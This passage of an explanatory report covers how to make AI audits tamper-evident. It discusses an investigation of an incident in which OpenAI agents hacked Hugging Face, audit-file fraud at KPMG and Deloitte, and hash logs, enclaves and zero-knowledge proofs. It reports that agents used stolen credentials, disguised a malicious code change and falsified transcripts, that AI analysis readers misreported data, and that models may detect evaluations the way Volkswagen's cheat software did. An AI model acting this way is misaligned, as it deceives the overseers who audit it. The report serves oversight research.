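Some of the AI analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI readers were "very credulous" and were often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The AI reader did not make clear that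 this was deceptive. The researchers had another AI reader review the case, and it suggested that the original account might have been too harsh because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

The researchers mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts as a check, though OpenAI might well have refused to send them to a competitor.

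METR says that without AI, the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available. This is clearly true, and it is also a reason to give investigators more time or more people. The researchers believed that a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' mistakes.

### Who decided what to leave out

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

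OpenAI commented on more than confidential material, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They wrote in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

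The footnote is unusually candid, but worrying. An accountant who admitted to weighing future invitations while drafting an opinion would have to address a self-interest threat. METR's concern was partly for other investigators and the public, since a company that regrets one invitation may not issue another. But that concern could soften the text just as self-interest would, and readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

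Critics mostly objected to the scope. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that OpenAI, in its own report, dated the agents' first internet access to 26 May and acknowledged that an internal team noticed. That access came a month before the period the researchers could examine. The agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after the period ended. The researchers also saw that a later group of agents had rediscovered the message board, but did not pursue it because it was out of scope.

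Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important parts. Shlegeris thought the break-in at OpenAI was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI employee, argued that AI companies could give outsiders access despite concerns about intellectual property, as the owners of nuclear and aircraft systems do.

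Politicians made similar complaints. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company may have limited an independent audit, and that the operation seemed broader than the company had acknowledged. His office cited nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had since discovered. In a letter, Representative Casar's office objected to "hand-picked investigators" with "six days of supervised access".

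The researchers defended the arrangement in their report. OpenAI had brought them in while its own investigation was under way, answered their questions openly during a very busy period and provided more data when the researchers showed that the first sets were incomplete. They thought this set an excellent precedent. No law obliged OpenAI to do this, and Platformer points out that the company did not have to publish so much detail.

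A narrow scope is acceptable if readers know about it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI asked METR to review only the methods and results of one set of experiments on its gpt-oss-120b model. METR (2025) described that scope as intentionally narrow, and its 17 recommendations were still useful. The Hugging Face report also stated its limits clearly. It is good evidence of how the agents reasoned and cooperated during one week in July, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, that its response was competent or that the danger is over, because those questions were out of scope.

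The more serious problem is that OpenAI set the limits of the audit. It said that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the affected system that day, but the researchers were not allowed to check this. An auditee that picks the dates can leave out its worst week, though OpenAI may not have done so. OpenAI will keep some of the same control in the embedded assessments announced in November. For instance, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo Research can speak to.

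One remedy is an investigator that does not need the company's permission. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, the commentators Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body for serious AI incidents that could compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States and has subpoena powers. Such a body could set its own dates and questions, but it would still need a way to tell whether the company had handed over everything.

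### Volkswagen and outside measurement

Sometimes outsiders can get evidence that the company does not control. Regulators could test Volkswagen's diesel cars on laboratory rollers as often as they liked, and the cars passed. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which suggested the equipment was not at fault.

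In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation explaining that Volkswagen's software recognised official tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

More laboratory tests would not have exposed this, because the cars would have kept their emissions low in each one. The regulators needed a measurement under different conditions, and the university researchers could make one without Volkswagen's permission because anyone can get a car. As Goyal and colleagues note, AI models are also becoming aware of evaluations, so a model that suspects it is being tested may not behave as it would in ordinary use.

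University researchers found the discrepancy through road measurements, but Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions for more than a year. It admitted to the software only after American regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation.

An outsider can do something similar with a released AI model by testing it through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer. This doesn't work for a model that only the developer can use, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In that case, Hugging Face had its own evidence. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face also reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, which matched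 what the researchers saw in the transcripts. The researchers had no such outside record for the agents' break-in at OpenAI itself.

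## Records that cannot be changed unnoticed

OpenAI could not edit Hugging Face's records, which made them a useful check on OpenAI's transcripts. An auditor's file needs similar protection against later changes by the auditor.

### Rules for audit files

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has inspected audit firms since Enron's collapse, sets detailed rules for accountants' audit records. Under *AS 1215*, its standard on audit documentation, an experienced auditor who had no part in the audit must be able to work out from the file what the team did, what it found, and who did and reviewed each piece of work. The file must also include information that contradicts the auditor's conclusions on significant issues.

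The auditor must finish the testing and reviews before releasing the report, and then has 14 days to assemble and close the file. After that, nobody may delete or discard anything. The auditor may add material, but each addition must state the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason. The standard does not require a signature. The firm must keep the file for at least seven years.

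The deadline used to be 45 days. The shorter deadline took effect for the largest firms with financial years starting on or after 15 December 2024, and for other firms a year later. When the PCAOB (2024) adopted the change, it reported that two investor groups had asked for two days, while some other commenters thought 14 days left too little time to deal with problems such as a computer failure. Bramwell points out in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that a shorter deadline also leaves less time for improper changes.

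Congress added criminal penalties in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 1519 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for anyone who knowingly alters, destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a current or expected federal investigation. Section 1520 requires accountants who audit companies with publicly traded securities to keep their workpapers for five years, with up to ten years in prison for knowingly and wilfully failing to do so.

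Section 1520 does not cover an organisation like METR when it reviews a risk report. Section 1519 applies to everyone, but only if they intend to obstruct or influence a federal matter. An evaluator who quietly softened a finding to stay on good terms with an AI company would probably break neither law.

### KPMG's altered files

The rules for accountants did not stop KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. When the PCAOB inspected 50 of its 2013-cycle audits, it found deficiencies in 23, a worse rate than the year before. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) recounts that Sweet brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015. KPMG apparently changed no files that year. It had already locked those for all but two of the listed audits.

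In March 2016 a PCAOB employee read out the names of 13 clients on the new list over the phone to a former colleague who now worked at KPMG. This time KPMG had issued its audit reports, but the 45 days had not run out, so the files were still open. Senior staff reviewed the files for seven banks on the list and suggested changes for the audit teams to make. To hide the purpose, one partner told colleagues that the reviews were routine and covered all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

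The PCAOB had often criticised how KPMG checked banks' allowances for bad loans, but in 2016 it made no such criticism and picked out two of the altered audits as good work it wanted to understand better. After learning of the scheme, it inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies of this kind in six.

The scheme came to light in 2017, when a KPMG partner received a warning about an inspection and suspected that the firm had inside information. KPMG reported the matter, admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty. The penalty also covered cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

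KPMG had the list and a motive in both 2015 and 2016, and the same rules applied. The main difference was that in 2015 it had already locked the files. This is good evidence for locking files early. KPMG now locks them within two business days, but it controls the lock itself, and its policy at the time allowed it to reopen a file in special circumstances.

Timestamps from a firm's own computers can also be falsified. Between November 2016 and May 2018, Deloitte auditors in Ontario reset their computer clocks to backdate sign-offs on more than 930 working papers in at least 39 audits, according to CPA Ontario (2023), the profession's regulator there. CPAB (2021), Canada's national audit regulator, found that this often happened after someone had run a Deloitte program that checks for missing or inconsistent sign-offs, such as a reviewer approving a paper before its author had signed it. The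 auditors seem to have used the program to find problems that they then hid by backdating.

### Hashes and timestamps

An outsider can detect such changes by keeping only the file's hash, which is a short fingerprint of it. SHA-256, a common method of computing hashes, produces 256 bits whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash (a collision).

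Suppose the auditor of the coding agent publishes the hash of the test plan before the first run. The hash does not reveal which tasks the auditor will use. When the auditor later releases the plan, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. If someone has changed "3,000 runs" to "2,000 runs" in the meantime, the hashes will not match. A hash published for this purpose is called a commitment.

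An audit file contains many documents, and their order matters. A hash chain covers both. Call the entries *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, and start with a row of zeros, *ℓ*₀. The hash at step *j* is

*ℓ*ⱼ = H(*ℓ*ⱼ₋₁ ∥ *e*ⱼ)

where H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Changing the third entry changes *ℓ*₃, which changes *ℓ*₄, and so on to the end. The final hash therefore depends on every entry and on their order.

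Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that a forger can't produce a different chain with the same number of entries and the same final hash without breaking the hash function. If two such chains existed, comparing their inputs step by step from the end would eventually reveal two different inputs with the same hash, which is a collision. Anyone who publishes a final hash should also publish the number of entries, so that this argument applies.

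A hash chain does not protect against changes made by whoever keeps it. KPMG could have changed an entry and recomputed all the later hashes in seconds, and the new chain would have been just as valid. Only someone outside the firm who had kept the old final hash would have noticed.

In 1991 the researchers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described how an outside service could timestamp documents without having to be trusted completely. The owner of a document sends its hash to the service, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it. The service never sees the document. A corrupt service could still sign a false date, so Haber and Stornetta had it link each timestamp to the one before, as in a hash chain. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert it between timestamps that other customers already held. A company they founded later printed a hash of its records in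 the New York Times every week, so a forger would also have had to alter the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a proposal for controlling and recording what AI agents do, explains that many services now issue timestamps and that EU law presumes the integrity of those from approved providers. Resetting a laptop's clock would not affect such a timestamp. But a timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time, not that it was the only version. An auditor could timestamp two opposite findings and later publish the more convenient one.

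### A Merkle tree over eight entries

To check a single entry against the final hash of a chain, a reader has to recompute every later step, which could take a million steps in a log with a million entries. A Merkle tree reduces the number to about 20.

Say the audit of the coding agent produces eight entries:

| Entry | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Test plan, with the claim and the criterion for passing |
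| 2 | Runs 1 to 1,000 |
| 3 | Runs 1,001 to 2,000 |
| 4 | Runs 2,001 to 3,000 |
| 5 | The auditor's review of the runs |
| 6 | The developer's comments |
| 7 | Finding |
| 8 | Correction to the finding |

The auditor hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. Repeating the pairing and hashing leaves a single hash, called the root.

```
                     root
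              /                \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
       h12     h34          h56     h78
      /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
```

A reader who has the root and a copy of the finding can now check that the finding is in the log. The auditor supplies three hashes, h8, h56 and h1234, which together make up an inclusion proof. The reader then takes four steps:

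1. Hash the finding to get h7.
2. Join h7 and h8, and hash them to get h78.
3. Join h56 and h78, and hash them to get h5678.
4. Join h1234 and h5678, and hash them to get the root.

If the result matches the published root, the finding is in the log exactly as the reader received it. The reader does not need to see the other seven entries, some of which may be confidential.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes are enough for 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes in a log of 10,000 agent actions, which matches the predicted 14 hashes of 32 bytes each.

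Someone who saw the log earlier will also want to know whether anyone has rewritten it since. A consistency proof shows that the new log begins with the entire old log, unchanged. When the log had four entries, its root was h1234. A reader who kept that root needs just one more hash, h5678, to check the new log. The reader joins the two and hashes the result, which should match the new root.

Suppose the developer persuades the auditor to replace a bad run in entry 3. That changes h3, h34 and h1234. The reader still has the old h1234, and nobody can produce a proof that connects it to the new root without finding a collision.

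### Different logs for different readers

The operator of a log signs each root, along with the number of entries and the time, so it cannot disown the root later. But the operator could still keep two logs, one for the regulator recording that a claim failed and one for customers recording that it passed, and sign the roots of both. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency proof. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove the fraud, but only if the regulator and a customer happened to compare theirs.

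Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, forked a test log in this way at ten different points. Their software detected all ten forks when roots were stored outside the log, but none without those roots, because each version was consistent with itself. This result follows almost directly from the design, so the test is more a check that the software works than a new finding.

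Witnesses are organisations that compare roots on everyone's behalf. Each witness keeps the last root it saw. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Readers ignore any root that too few witnesses have signed.

How many signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures, an operator who wants them to accept two conflicting roots needs four signatures on each, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. In general, with *n* witnesses and a minimum of *k* signatures, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses would have to sign both roots. If three signatures out of five were enough, a single dishonest witness could make the fraud possible. However, if four are required, two witnesses with broken servers could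 hold up the log.

Witnessing a log should be easy, since it involves checking hashes and requires no knowledge of AI or access to confidential documents. The members of the AI Evaluator Forum could witness one another's logs. They may have funders in common, as Bak-Coleman complains, so it would be sensible to add witnesses from outside the field, such as a university library or a national archive.

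### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false certificate for Google's sites. Someone used it to spy on people in Iran, and Google learned of the certificate only after a user there reported a browser warning.

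Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which became a published standard in 2013. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs, built as Merkle trees, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that lack signed promises from log operators to include them. According to Zhang, the system now protects billions of certificates.

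Public logs of web certificates have exposed serious misconduct. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had not requested. Symantec, which had issued it, at first reported 23 improper test certificates, but further searches found more than 2,500. Browsers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

Logs have also failed. In 2020 attackers broke into a server and may have obtained the signing key of a log run by the company DigiCert, which had to retire the log. In 2021 a single bit flipped in another DigiCert log, probably because of a hardware fault. The log's signed root no longer matched its contents, and since nobody can repair such a log without detection, DigiCert had to close it to new entries. Websites kept working because their certificates were also in other logs. An auditor would be wise to use more than one log for the same reason.

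A log can also work correctly while nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the security company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025, even though it runs a service that alerts customers to such certificates. The designers of Certificate Transparency had expected users of the logs to compare roots, as witnesses do, but this never became routine.

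AI audits lack two things that made Certificate Transparency work reasonably well. Chrome can reject a certificate that isn't in a log, but nobody rejects an audit report for being unlogged. A regulator could change that by accepting only logged reports, and so could the AI Evaluator Forum by requiring logging in AEF-1. Every website owner also has a reason to search the certificate logs for its own name, but it's less clear who would search a log of audit findings. The most likely readers are probably journalists, rival developers and other evaluators.

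### Whether a blockchain helps

Bindschaedler and colleagues store their roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers that is very hard for any one party to rewrite. They compared five options on paper and consider this the only one that doesn't require the two sides of a dispute to agree in advance on whom to trust. A reader of a timestamp has to trust the service that issued it, whereas anyone can look up a root on a public blockchain, even if the log's operator has gone out of business.

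The advantage is fairly small because readers still have to know which blockchain account belongs to the auditor, and the auditor has to announce this somewhere else. Readers who can agree on that can probably agree on a list of witnesses too. The blockchain also holds only the roots, so if the auditor loses the file, a root proves that a log existed but can't be used to recover its contents.

The choice of where to store roots involves a tradeoff between cost and the risk of delay. With one root for every 100 events, storing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main network of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These figures are based on measured computing work and assumed fees. At the same fees, an auditor who stored one root a day for 60 days would pay about $413 on the main network or 14 cents on the cheaper one. However,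 the cheaper networks often rely on a single operator to process transactions, which can delay a root.

The researchers did not test a blockchain against any alternative, and they concede that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. The parties to an AI safety audit normally have. A blockchain would be more useful for checking a treaty between rival governments that could not agree on any witness. In other audits, it would be reasonable to add one as an extra witness, but it would be a poor replacement for the other witnesses.

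### What logging AI agents costs

Much of an auditor's evidence comes from a company's own log of what its agents did, and the same methods can protect that log from the moment an agent acts. Two research systems from 2026, the Agent Flight Recorder and RuntimeGuard-AI V2, give an idea of the overhead. Beshane (2026) built RuntimeGuard-AI V2, described in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, to record whether a company's rules allowed or blocked each request to an AI system.

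| | Agent Flight Recorder | RuntimeGuard-AI V2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical time per record | 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log | 142 microseconds, or 16 milliseconds if it saves each record to disk before replying |
| Other measured costs | 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log | 97 milliseconds to build and sign a Merkle tree over 100,000 records |
| What it does not guarantee | That every action reaches the log; that entries are true after someone takes over the computer | That the model really ran; that a dishonest signer keeps only one history; that the system complies with the law |

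An agent usually takes seconds to complete each step, so a delay of 48 microseconds is negligible. Most of the tests used artificial data, but 38 events from real coding agents showed a similar pattern.

Beshane is mainly concerned with crashes. A system that replies before saving the record is fast, but a power cut in between destroys the evidence of something that has already happened. Saving each record first took about 113 times as long. RuntimeGuard therefore gives the user a signed receipt showing whether the record had been saved to disk. A user who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record, and the operator will find it hard to deny that one existed.

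The slower setting handled only about 242 records a second, which could be too few for a large AI company. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face. If 20,000 agents each acted once every ten seconds, they would produce 2,000 records a second. A company could run several logs side by side. It could also save records in batches, but a crash might then lose the last batch.

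The missing guarantees matter more than the delays. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals. If an agent acts without going through the recorder, the log does not record the action, though hardware attestation could make the recorder harder to bypass. The recorder also leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly to protect privacy and intellectual property. An auditor could therefore use it to look for attempts at subversion, but not to check OpenAI's claim that the reasoning behind them "would be detectable".

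### Corrections, deletions and dangerous content

When nobody can edit a log, the auditor corrects a mistake by adding a new entry. Suppose entry 7 records that the coding agent took no forbidden action in 3,000 runs. A week later, a reviewer notices that the agent used someone else's password in run 2,118. The auditor leaves entry 7 unchanged and adds entry 8, which gives the date, the author, the reason for the correction and the hash of entry 7. AS 1215 requires much the same of accountants, except for the hash. With one failure in 3,000 runs, the corrected finding is that the test neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

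Readers may still miss the correction. The developer could keep showing customers entry 7 with a valid inclusion proof, which shows that the original finding is in the log but not that it is up to date. The auditor should therefore publish the correction wherever the finding appeared, and readers should check the log up to the latest signed root for later entries that refer to the finding.

Deletion is harder. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people demand the erasure of personal data about them in some circumstances. If entry 3 contained a customer's medical history, the auditor might have to either break the law or delete the data and make the log's proofs fail. To avoid this, the auditor can keep documents outside the log and put only their hashes in it. The auditor can then delete a document, leave its hash in place and add an entry with the date and legal reason for the deletion.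 All the proofs for the other entries still work.

However, Beshane warns that a plain hash can reveal short or predictable data. Someone who suspects that a hash conceals a ten-digit phone number can try all ten billion possibilities in seconds on a computer with a good graphics card. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the data before hashing it, and deleting the string along with the data.

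Another option is to encrypt each document and destroy the key when the document has to be erased. In the Agent Flight Recorder, each event's key is derived from a batch key, so the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that whether this satisfies the GDPR depends on the country and on whether the remaining details, such as times and tool names, could still identify someone.

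A developer could also use privacy as an excuse to get evidence deleted. If a transcript embarrassed it, the developer might find a customer's name in it and insist that the auditor delete the whole transcript. If the auditor stores names and other personal details as separate entries from the start, it can delete the name and keep the rest of the transcript.

Dangerous content usually needs to be kept secret rather than deleted. If a model wrote accurate instructions for making a pathogen, the auditor may need the transcript as evidence but can't publish it. The auditor can hash each paragraph of the report separately, again with random strings, and build a small Merkle tree over the paragraphs. The public version shows a hash in place of each redacted paragraph, so readers can count the redactions and check that the remaining text is unaltered. An official allowed to see a redacted paragraph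 can check that it is the original. The Agent Flight Recorder works similarly, and an investigator who needs three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to only those three.

The hash does not show whether a redacted paragraph was dangerous or merely embarrassing. Someone independent still has to read it and decide.

### False entries

A log preserves whatever is entered in it, including false entries. The auditors in Gujarat who invented pollution readings could have hashed and timestamped them, and honest witnesses would have signed the log's roots. If OpenAI had put its transcripts of the Hugging Face attack in a log after the event, the log would have preserved the parts that agents had already falsified.

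A false entry recorded early is at least harder to adjust later. An auditor who has committed to an invented reading can't change it to match a second measurement taken ten days afterwards, though someone still has to take that measurement.

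## Proving which model was tested and that no result is missing

An audit log can mislead readers even if every entry is true and nobody can change it. The developer may have given the auditor a different model from the one customers use, or someone may have kept unfavourable runs out of the log.

### What counts as the same model

A developer can identify a model by hashing its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. This is much more reliable than using a product name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users too much. Comparing hashes of the weights from before and after the update would have revealed the change.

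A hash of a model's weights does not cover its system prompt. Someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok without permission, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The hash of Grok's weights would presumably have been the same before and after the change.

The coding agent's identity should therefore cover the whole configuration that the claim names:

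| Part | A change customers might not notice |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | A smaller or older model answers when the servers are busy |
| Number format | The developer rounds the weights to save memory |
| System prompt | A new line tells the agent to finish tasks without asking |
| Filters | A filter blocks fewer commands |
| Tools | The agent gains access to stored passwords |
| Limits | The agent reasons for less time or sees less of the conversation |

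*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes several of these changes and points out that they save a provider money and are hard to detect from the replies if the provider makes them only occasionally.

The developer can hash each part separately, adding a random string to short ones such as the prompt, and then hash the results together. Readers can then see that the system prompt changed between two audits without being able to read either version. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI systems that help score grant applications. Before scoring begins, the agency would publish a signed list of approved hashes covering the model, prompt template, scoring rules and software. Bicakci prefers that an independent body keep the list, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest.

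Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt gives the tested system a new identity, just as replacing the model does, so the auditor should say in advance which changes void a finding. New weights or tools normally should void it. After a small change to the prompt, the auditor might repeat 300 of the 3,000 runs, although this would reveal only a large change in the failure rate.

Publishing a hash also doesn't stop a developer from running a different version. The developer could give the auditor a careful version of the agent, publish that version's hash and serve customers a cheaper one. Readers need evidence that the hashed files produced the results. Special hardware or a cryptographic proof can provide it.

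### An audit in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering its memory. It also supports hardware attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around these two features:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test, which consists of a program and a set of questions.
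2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a public key and a matching secret key. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and a hash of the image, and the enclave publishes it.
3. The developer checks the statement, then encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and calculates one overall score.
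5. The chip signs a second statement, which links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The enclave publishes this in a transparency log and shuts down.
6. When a customer uses the model later, a new enclave loads it and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

A reader of the score first checks the signature against the chip maker's public key. Next, the reader compares the hash of the software image with an approved hash, which anyone can reproduce by building the image from its source code. Finally, the reader compares the hashes of the model and the test with the hashes the developer and auditor announced.

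The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train on them, and the auditor never sees the weights. But the auditor also gets no transcripts, so if the coding agent failed 30 of 3,000 runs, the auditor would not know whether all 30 failures had the same cause. The test program could release more detail, but that would increase the risk of leaking the developer's secrets.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. Because the enclave had little memory, they used a copy of the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. For comparison, they also ran that copy on an ordinary processor and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for such models.

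| | Enclave, 4-bit | Ordinary processor, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself made little difference to the scores, but it cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. If each run of the coding agent used 10,000 tokens, 3,000 runs would take about 189 days on one such enclave and less than two days on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPUs with built-in enclaves could bring the extra cost down to about five times. Such GPUs already existed in 2025, but according to the paper, an enclave could not yet span several of them, which the largest models would require.

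The difference in accuracy matters because customers may be using the 16-bit model. In the design, another enclave does the rounding, and the chip signs a statement that the small copy came from the full model. This shows the copy's origin but not that it behaves like the full model, which is a serious weakness for a claim about a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

### Trust in the chip maker

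Anyone who obtains the chip maker's signing keys could sign a false result. In the prototype, the hardware vendor is Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so readers of an Anthropic audit might want a signature from another vendor as well. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties can run the same audit on chips from several makers and let readers choose which to trust. But a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the model or the questions.

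Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, some of which require physical access. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia's paper on its H100 chip lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" among the threats the chip's protection does not cover. A developer with the chips in its own data centre could spend months on such an attack, so an audit enclave should probably run on premises the developer does not control.

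### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. An early paper on using such proofs for evaluations, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), proved that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated score on public inputs.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. The auditor then reveals the questions, and the developer returns the model's answers with a proof that the committed weights produced them. The developer sees the questions, which it would not in an enclave, so it has to commit first to prevent it from adjusting the model to them. It could still train its next model on them, so the auditor needs new questions each time.

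The proof represents the model's calculation as equations between polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x*. If the developer falsifies any step, two polynomials that should be the same will differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so comparing them at one random point will almost certainly expose the difference. If there are about 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, the chance of missing it is at most *d* in 2¹²⁴. The developer also adds random values to mask the weights.

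These proofs now take much less computation. In 2024 a system called zkLLM could handle a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This model has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), published the same month, presents a system that can produce proofs for longer texts but does not hide the weights.

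| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model in the measurements below | 7 billion parameters | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| Time to make a proof | 388 seconds for one reply | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of the proof | 0.18 MB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check it | 2.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

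The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which also describes a check that takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and are based on FlashProve's average speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

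FlashProve would already suit a multiple-choice test. By default it checks one token of the reply, which is enough if the answer is a single letter. At 1,024 tokens per question, one H100 could prove the answers to 3,000 questions in about eight hours, and checking the proofs would take about 14 hours on a 24-thread processor. These times are practical for an audit, although proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally on the same text.

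The coding agent is a much harder case because its runs may be far longer than 1,024 tokens and FlashProve does not check random sampling, which most AI products use to choose their words. FlashProve also covers only a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because ordinary AI software rounds slightly differently from one run to the next. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. The proofs would cover what customers receive only if the developer served them the whole-number version. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

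Solberg measured how much accuracy a model loses when it switches to whole numbers. The whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model answered 81.8% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the original. On ordinary text, its first choice of the next token differed from the original's about 14% of the time. Sable covers random sampling and texts of up to 16,384 tokens, but about 19,000 of its proofs would be enough to reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

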